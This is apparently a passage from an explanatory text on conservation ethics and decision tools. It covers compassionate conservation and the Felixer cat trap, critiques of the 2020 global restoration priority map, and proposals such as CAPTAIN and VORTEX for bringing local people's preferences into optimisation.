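Arian Wallach, Marc Bekoff and colleagues argued against such killing in 2018. They support "compassionate conservation", which starts from the principle of doing no harm and holds that each wild animal matters for its own sake, whether its species is rare or common, native or introduced. A cat in the desert can suffer as much as a bilby, and it did nothing wrong by being born there. On this view, conservationists may not kill the cat to save another species. They should look for ways to live with the animals that are there. On Middle Island in Victoria, for example, guard dogs protect a colony of little penguins from foxes.

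Matt Hayward and other critics replied in 2019 that refusing to kill also leads to animal deaths. Bush Heritage Australia estimates that feral cats kill more than 1.5 billion native animals a year. That is about 250 per cat even if there are 6 million feral cats, the highest estimate that Moseby and colleagues give. The native animals can suffer too, and some belong to species that may disappear. Guard dogs can protect a penguin colony but not animals spread across a desert.

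Supporters of compassionate conservation can answer that killing an animal is worse than failing to stop another animal from killing. This is where the two sides differ most deeply, and counting dead bilbies can't resolve it. Someone who adds up harms will think the trap should fire if *B* is large enough. Wallach and colleagues object to adding up harms at all, so giving *S* a very high value reproduces their conclusion about the trap but not their reason for it.

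They also argue that lethal programs often achieve little, which field trials can test. The figure of 250 deaths per cat overstates how many animals one firing saves, since another cat may take over the territory and some of the prey would have died anyway. Their critics partly agree on this point. The Invasive Species Council, an Australian campaign group that defends 1080 as essential for many threatened species, considers it unethical to kill animals without a conservation benefit and wants more research on how the poison affects their welfare. By that standard, a permanent program that got the same results as the other three south-western trials would be hard to defend unless native animals were clearly benefiting.

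### The regulator's conditions and Indigenous land managers

Australia's pesticide regulator registered the Felixer in late 2022. Under the conditions in *Feral cat management tool*, a guide for land managers, users must run each unit without poison for at least two weeks, and may not arm it if it wrongly classifies more than 0.5% of other animals as targets. Where dingoes are protected, users also may not run it around them during the whelping season. Moseby and colleagues had set a limit of 5% for their trial and recorded no mistakes.

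A device can meet a limit on its overall error rate and still pose a serious risk to one species. Suppose 1,000 native animals pass, 20 of them devils, and the device misclassifies only four animals, all devils. Its overall error rate is 0.4%, which is within the limit if the limit applies to all species together, but it would have sprayed one in five devils. A separate limit for each vulnerable species would catch this.

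New South Wales adds its own rules in NSW EPA's *Pesticide Control (1080 Felixer Cartridge) Order 2022*. Users need training, a risk assessment of the site and the landholder's written consent. They must put up signs and give everyone with land within a kilometre 72 hours' notice, including a warning about pets. An individual who breaks the rules faces a fine of up to A$60,000. The notice gives neighbours time to restrain their animals, but they cannot refuse the trap under the order.

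Indigenous groups have helped to test the device. PestSmart, an Australian pest-control website, lists two Indigenous ranger groups among those that ran or supported early trials. Andry Sculthorpe of the Tasmanian Aboriginal Centre co-wrote the Tasmanian study, which included lungtalanana (Clarke Island), one of the places where land managers were considering using Felixers. Taking part in a trial suggests that a group is interested in controlling cats, but it doesn't mean the group approves of the poison or of leaving the decision to a machine.

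Some Indigenous land managers prefer other methods or see cats differently. At Kiwirrkurra in the Gibson Desert, expert trackers hunt cats on foot and eat them. In 2020 Rachel Paltridge and colleagues, some of them from the community, described how this hunting also helps to protect bilbies and great desert skinks. A cat poisoned by a Felixer is not safe to eat. In 1995 Bruce Rose reported that many Aboriginal people in central Australia regarded long-established introduced animals as belonging to the country. Where people hold that view, a trap whose classifier identifies every cat correctly can still target animals they would not have chosen to kill.

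## Global priority maps and the people who live on the land

People whose land appears on a world map of conservation priorities may never hear of the map, unlike neighbours of a Felixer, who get 72 hours' notice. Yet governments and donors may use it to decide where to spend money. Strassburg, Iribarrem and colleagues published the best-known map of this kind in *Global priority areas for ecosystem restoration* (2020). They ranked the 2.87 billion hectares of natural ecosystems that people have converted to cropland and pasture, and estimated that restoring the top 15% could prevent 60% of expected extinctions and absorb 299 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide.

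### What the 2020 map optimized

The researchers used an exact optimizer called PLANGEA, which does not learn from data. It divides the land into cells about 5 kilometres across and decides how much of each to restore:

$$\text{maximize }\sum_i \frac{w_s s_i+w_b b_i}{c_i}\,x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the amount of cell *i* that the plan restores, $s_i$ the carbon it would absorb, $b_i$ the benefit to species and $c_i$ the cost. The total area restored is limited, for example to 15% of converted land. Strassburg and colleagues call the choice of $w_s$ and $w_b$, the weights for carbon and species, "a subjective decision" for decision-makers. They tried ten settings of the weights.

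The benefit to species comes from a formula for extinction risk, which the researchers applied to about 20,000 mammals, birds and amphibians:

$$\text{risk}=1-\left(\frac{\text{habitat now}}{\text{original habitat}}\right)^{0.25}$$

A species with a sixteenth of its original habitat left has an extinction risk of 50%. Restoring another sixteenth lowers that risk by about 9.5 percentage points, but by only 2.5 points for a species that still has half its habitat, so PLANGEA favours places where many species have little left. It measures original habitat from the land as it was before people settled it. Unlike the 2019 tree map, PLANGEA allows each cell to be restored only to ecosystems that the researchers estimate it once had, so it does not propose forest on former grassland.

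The results depend heavily on the goal. The table shows what restoring 15% of converted land achieves, as a share of the best possible result.

| Goal | Species benefit | Carbon benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Species only | 100% | 73% |
| Carbon only | 65% | 100% |
| Lowest cost only | 34% | 39% |
| Species and carbon | 95% | 89% |
| Species, carbon and cost | 91% | 82% |

The last plan costs 27% less than the one above it and loses little of either benefit. Critics examined this plan most closely.

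### Who lives on the chosen land

In *Restoration prioritization must be informed by marginalized people* (2022), Fleischman, Coleman and colleagues urged policymakers not to use the map in its current form. They asked who lives in the priority areas, who would pay for restoration, and who gets to decide. Their main example is the Indian state of Kerala, most of which the map marks as a priority. Kerala has 33 million people, and many of its farmers grow crops among trees that store a lot of carbon and shelter a lot of wildlife. Restoring the original forest would require farmers to give up this land, and the forest would take centuries to mature.

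The formula counts these people only through the cost, which is 40 years of lost farming profit plus the expense of restoration. This can give poor farmers' land a higher priority. Suppose two hectares offer the same benefit and each costs $2,000 to restore. Farming would have earned one owner $4,000 and the other $1,000. The total costs are $6,000 and $3,000, so the poorer farmer's hectare scores twice as high. But that farmer's family may eat most of what it grows, and could suffer more from losing the land. Fleischman and colleagues add that poor farmers often lack secure land rights, which makes it easier to displace them.

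In *Recognizing the equity implications of restoration priority maps*, Schultz, Brockington and colleagues (2022) measured which places the map prioritizes. About 85% of the top-priority cells are in the tropics. Following the map would mean restoring 96.7% of the farmland in the Philippines and 83.9% in Nepal, but 0.1% in the United States and even less in Germany. Countries had more priority land if they were poorer, more unequal or more dependent on farming. Within tropical countries, places with fewer lights at night, a rough sign of less development, were also somewhat more likely to rank highly. Several of these researchers had co-written the objection, but they used the original map and its definition of farmland. They acknowledge that no country could give up nearly all its farms, so the percentages are best read as a measure of how unevenly the map spreads the burden.

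Another dispute concerned the carbon already on farms. Strassburg and colleagues had assumed that plants on all converted land held 6 tonnes of carbon per hectare. Doelman and Stehfest (2022), in *The risks of overstating the climate benefits of ecosystem restoration*, pointed out that farmland with many trees holds far more, averaging 97 tonnes per hectare in Indonesia. Strassburg's team then excluded the natural vegetation that survives among fields from the land available for restoration and ran the program again. The carbon gain fell by only 4.6%. Assuming 40 tonnes per hectare in all mixed landscapes, without choosing new land, lowered the gain by 8.6%.

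The world total therefore seems fairly robust to this error, but the map is less so. In the first of these tests, the area of mixed farmland in the plan fell by about half, so a correction that barely changes the world total can decide whether a particular village is a priority.

According to Mongabay's *Who decides on priorities for ecosystem restoration* (2022), Strassburg's team also replied to Fleischman and colleagues that well-planned restoration can create jobs and income, that a global analysis could not include such local detail, and that the map was only "a starting point". The original paper had already called for local planning that respects the informed preferences of Indigenous peoples and local communities.

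That fairly describes what the researchers intended, but it does not answer the objection about timing. Fleischman and colleagues argue that if consultation starts after the map exists, poor communities have to argue against a decision that powerful people have already made. They note that the United Nations' forest carbon programme made similar promises, which did not prevent human rights abuses. The title adds to the problem. The ecologist Matthew Fagan told Mongabay that people are so keen to plant trees that they will act on anything called a "priority".

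The method can include social goals. Planners using PLANGEA in Brazil's dry Caatinga region have added job creation as a criterion. Doing this for the whole world would require comparable data on land rights and livelihoods, and someone would still have to choose how much weight to give social goals.

### The case for and against global maps

Wyborn and Evans (2021), in *Conservation needs to break free from global priority mapping*, object to the whole approach. They accept that global maps once transformed conservation, but doubt that they are still useful and worry that they crowd out other research. They want researchers to build global understanding from detailed local knowledge. A group that included Strassburg replied in *Conservation needs to integrate knowledge across scales*, agreeing that conservation must have local roots but calling the choice between local and global knowledge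 a "false dichotomy".

The 2020 results give some support to the group's side. Restoring 5% of converted land prevents between 7% and 43% of the expected extinctions, depending on which land is restored. Villagers may know every bird in their valley without knowing that one species has lost its habitat everywhere else. Local projects planned separately can also duplicate one another, the problem complementarity was meant to solve.

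Sharing restoration among countries makes it less efficient globally. When Strassburg and colleagues modelled every country restoring 15% of its own converted land, the benefits fell by 28% for species and 29% for carbon, and costs rose by 52%. Doelman and Stehfest think this version is more realistic and should have been more prominent. Someone who believes that rich countries should give up farmland too might accept the loss. Rich countries could instead pay for restoration in the tropics, but the money may not reach the people who lose their farms.

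A world map is therefore more useful for choosing which regions to examine more closely than for choosing fields. Marion Pfeifer, one of Fleischman's co-authors, doubts even that use. Pfeifer told Mongabay that nobody needs a map to learn that the tropics are rich in species and carbon.

### How gaps in species records tilt a plan

Every objective that counts species depends on where people have looked for them. In 2021 Alice Hughes and colleagues examined 742 million animal records and found that they covered less than 7% of the globe, with especially poor coverage of the tropics. Records also tend to cluster near roads and cities.

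Suppose two valleys each have 100 species. Surveyors have found 80 in the valley with a road and 30 in the remote one. A program that maximizes recorded species will choose the first valley, even if the species in the second live nowhere else. If the first valley then becomes a reserve, researchers will visit it more often and add more records, which widens the gap. Complementarity doesn't correct this, because a program can't count the species a site adds if nobody has recorded them.

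Strassburg and colleagues avoided much of this bias by using maps of each species' whole range, refined with data on altitude and habitat, instead of individual sightings. But only mammals, birds and amphibians had complete enough maps, so plants, insects and fish have a weight of zero. The researchers note that mammals, birds and amphibians face roughly the same extinction risk as less well-studied groups. That supports using them to estimate overall risk, but groups with the same average risk can still need protection in different places.

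Range maps can also be wrong about what a species needs. Pfeifer points out that some animals listed as dependent on forest also live on farms with trees. The formula counts a gain for these animals when such a farm becomes forest, even though they already lived there.

Planners can adjust for the number of surveys, use models to predict which species live in places nobody has surveyed, or pay for new surveys before they choose. Models help least where records are scarcest, because they are built from the same records. People who live in the remote valley may know much of what the records lack, which is another reason to involve them before the program runs.

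### How CAPTAIN would learn from local people

In 2026, the developers of the reinforcement-learning program CAPTAIN proposed a way to combine global data with local wishes (Silvestro, Goria and colleagues, *Reconciling top-down and bottom-up conservation priorities with reinforcement learning from human feedback*). CAPTAIN would first produce a plan from data on species, threats and costs. Local people would then respond to the plan, and the program would turn their responses into an additional reward and train again. This cycle would repeat until the plan was satisfactory. The paper reports no trial with a real community and no results from simulated ones.

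People could respond by choosing between pairs of plans. The program would fit a score *r* to each plan so that the scores match the choices, using a standard formula called the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(X\text{ preferred to }Y)=\frac{e^{r_X}}{e^{r_X}+e^{r_Y}}$$

Plans X and Y score equally if people split evenly between them, and X must score about 1.1 higher if 75% prefer it. Choosing between two maps is easier than putting a number on each, but it can hide the fact that people reject both. If both plans take a village's grazing land, people who dislike both will still raise the score of whichever one they choose.

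They could also mark places on a map, such as hunting grounds or sacred sites. The program would turn each mark into a penalty or reward that is highest at the mark and fades gradually with distance. This suits a hunting ground with vague edges better than a walled burial ground, where some of the penalty would also apply to surrounding land that nobody minds being used.

A language model would convert people's spoken or written survey answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and then convert those numbers into preferences. This lets people raise matters that no one thought to ask about, but it is also the hardest conversion for them to check. A herder can see whether a mark on a map is on the right hill, but can't see whether a list of numbers reflects a complaint about last year's drought.

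A factor called α sets how much the human reward counts relative to the ecological one. Suppose the program adds α times the human score to the ecological score. Plan A scores 10 for ecology and 2 with local people, while plan B scores 8 and 5. When α is 0, the human score has no effect and the program picks A. The plans tie when α is two-thirds, and the program picks B at any higher value. Silvestro and colleagues suggest trying several values to show the trade-offs. Whoever picks the final value decides how far local wishes can change the plan, so a government could hold a long consultation and then set α so close to zero that the consultation has almost no effect.

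### Average satisfaction or the worst-off group

Local people disagree with one another too. Suppose the program has scored two plans for three groups.

| Plan | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.1 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

A program that maximizes the average picks X, which nearly ignores group 3. Silvestro and colleagues consider giving vulnerable groups a higher weight. In this example, Y wins once group 3 has more than 37.5% of the total weight instead of a third. But planners would have to know in advance which group needs protection and how much. The researchers therefore prefer a rule known as MaxMin, which chooses the plan with the highest score for whichever group is worst off:

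$$\text{maximize }\min_i R_i$$

Here $R_i$ is the score of group *i*. This rule picks Y, and no majority can outvote group 3 however large it is.

The rule can leave everyone else much worse off. If a third plan gave the groups 0.9, 0.9 and 0.59, the rule would still pick Y, so groups 1 and 2 would each lose 0.3 to spare group 3 a loss of 0.01.

The rule also requires scores that mean the same thing for every group, and choices between pairs of plans do not supply them. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 0.6 to both of group 3's scores would fit its choices equally well. X would then give group 3 a score of 0.7, and Y would give it 1.2. The lowest score for any group would be 0.7 under X and 0.6 under Y, so the rule would switch to X even though no group's preferences had changed. The designers would need a fixed reference point, such as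 a score of zero for leaving the land as it is, and a way to compare how much each group stands to gain or lose.

### Who counts as a group, and what people can refuse

Planners would identify the groups before the program collects any feedback, and their choice of groups can decide the result. Suppose group 3 consists of 10 herding households and group 2 of 90 farming households. If the planners combine them as "villagers", the group's average score under X is 0.82, which hides the herders' loss, and the worst-off rule now picks X. Women's losses can be hidden in the same way if the planners treat each household as having one opinion.

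Adding groups also has risks. Silvestro and colleagues note that hunter-gatherers, informal miners, fishers and extractive industries may all use the same area. If a mining company counts as a group and gives a low score to every plan that limits its digging, the rule will mostly favor the company. Any group can also exaggerate its unhappiness to gain influence.

The researchers warn of elite capture, in which the people who are most vocal, easiest to reach or most familiar with computers dominate the feedback. The worst-off rule protects one group from another, but it doesn't stop a leader from answering on behalf of everyone in a group. The proposal relies on conservation charities, universities and civil society groups to run the workshops and software as neutral facilitators, but a charity that raises money to create reserves may not be neutral about whether there should be one.

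Sacred sites raise a more basic problem. If a plan that disturbs a burial ground loses 5 points, the program will accept the disturbance for an ecological gain of 6. Raising the penalty to 50 only means that the gain must be larger. People who believe that no gain could justify the disturbance need a constraint that removes the site from the land the program can select. The same applies to consent. Even the best plan under the worst-off rule may leave a group at 0.2, and a community with a real right to refuse must be able to reject every plan. Silvestro and colleagues partly allow for this by suggesting that the program return several acceptable plans for people to discuss instead of a single best one.

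Before any workshop, the researchers would test the software on language models playing local officials and community representatives. The tests would show which kind of feedback the program handles best, how much it needs before a plan changes, and what it does with contradictory answers. This could save villagers from sitting through trials of faulty software. The researchers state that such models cannot reproduce people's authority or experience, that their training data leave out much Indigenous knowledge, and that they must never replace real consultation. Even if everyone respects that limit, if the tests with simulated participants favour the kind of feedback that is easiest for a computer to process, real people may later have to express themselves in that form.

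### Other ways to involve people

Interactive planning software lets people test objectives, as Planscape does for California's forests. From 2008, fishers, divers and conservationists on California's south coast used the website MarineMap to draw their own networks of marine reserves. The software checked each drawing against scientific guidelines on size and spacing, and the state built its final network largely from these proposals. With this approach, people negotiate the trade-offs, so nobody needs a formula for satisfaction, but it works only for those who take part. In 2010, a new reserve farther north, at Stewarts Point, closed shore where the Kashia Band of Pomo Indians had long gathered food, and the state later had to change the rules.

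Language models could make such software easier to use. Sims, Maina and Tuda (2026) present a conceptual framework in *Large Language Models for Marine Protected Area Design and Management Planning*. They argue that these models are most useful inside existing planning tools, and that designing them with local users could help places with few specialists.

Xiong and Tambe (2025), in *VORTEX*, go further and use a language model to write part of the reward. An organisation keeps its existing objective, and a manager types a wish in ordinary language. The language model turns the wish into a bonus for certain people or places:

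$$\text{new reward}=\text{existing reward}+\text{bonus}$$

An ordinary optimizer then produces a plan. The language model compares the result with the previous one and suggests how to change the bonus, and the cycle repeats. In the paper's public health example, one round lowers the main score from 82.4 to 80.7 but raises the preferred group's share of help from 22% to 27.5%.

The same method could direct ranger patrols. Suppose a program sends patrols where they are expected to find the most snares, and a manager asks it to visit remote villages "slightly more". The language model might add a bonus of 2 snares for each such visit. A patrol expected to find 9 snares near a remote village would score 11 and be chosen over one expected to find 10 elsewhere. With a bonus of half a snare, it would score 9.5 and the program would choose the other patrol.

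Xiong and Tambe report that VORTEX met people's stated wishes better than other methods while keeping performance on the main task high. They also prove, under certain assumptions, that it reaches a plan where neither goal can improve without a loss to the other. But many plans can meet that condition, and they may treat the villages very differently. Managers don't have to set a weight between the goals, but the method still uses one, which depends on how a language model interprets "slightly". The stated wishes also come from the people who run the program, so villagers who want fewer patrols would need a way to submit theirs.

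Indigenous rangers in Kakadu National Park, in northern Australia, took part earlier, when people were deciding what to measure. Para grass, an introduced plant, had spread over wetlands where magpie geese feed. The geese are an important food for the Bininj, the Aboriginal people of the area, and a sign that their country is healthy. Working with CSIRO and Microsoft, rangers filmed the wetlands with drones, and machine-learning software mapped the grass and counted the geese. In 2021 Jennifer Macdonald and colleagues described how Traditional Owners helped write the rules for using the drones, including where they could fly.

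The software in Kakadu only measures, and people use the results to decide where to control the grass, so nobody has to convert the cultural value of a wetland into points. This approach can't choose between thousands of wetlands across a continent, which CAPTAIN is meant to do. It also worked in a park that Traditional Owners jointly manage, whereas many people living in the priority areas on the 2020 map have no such legal power over their land.
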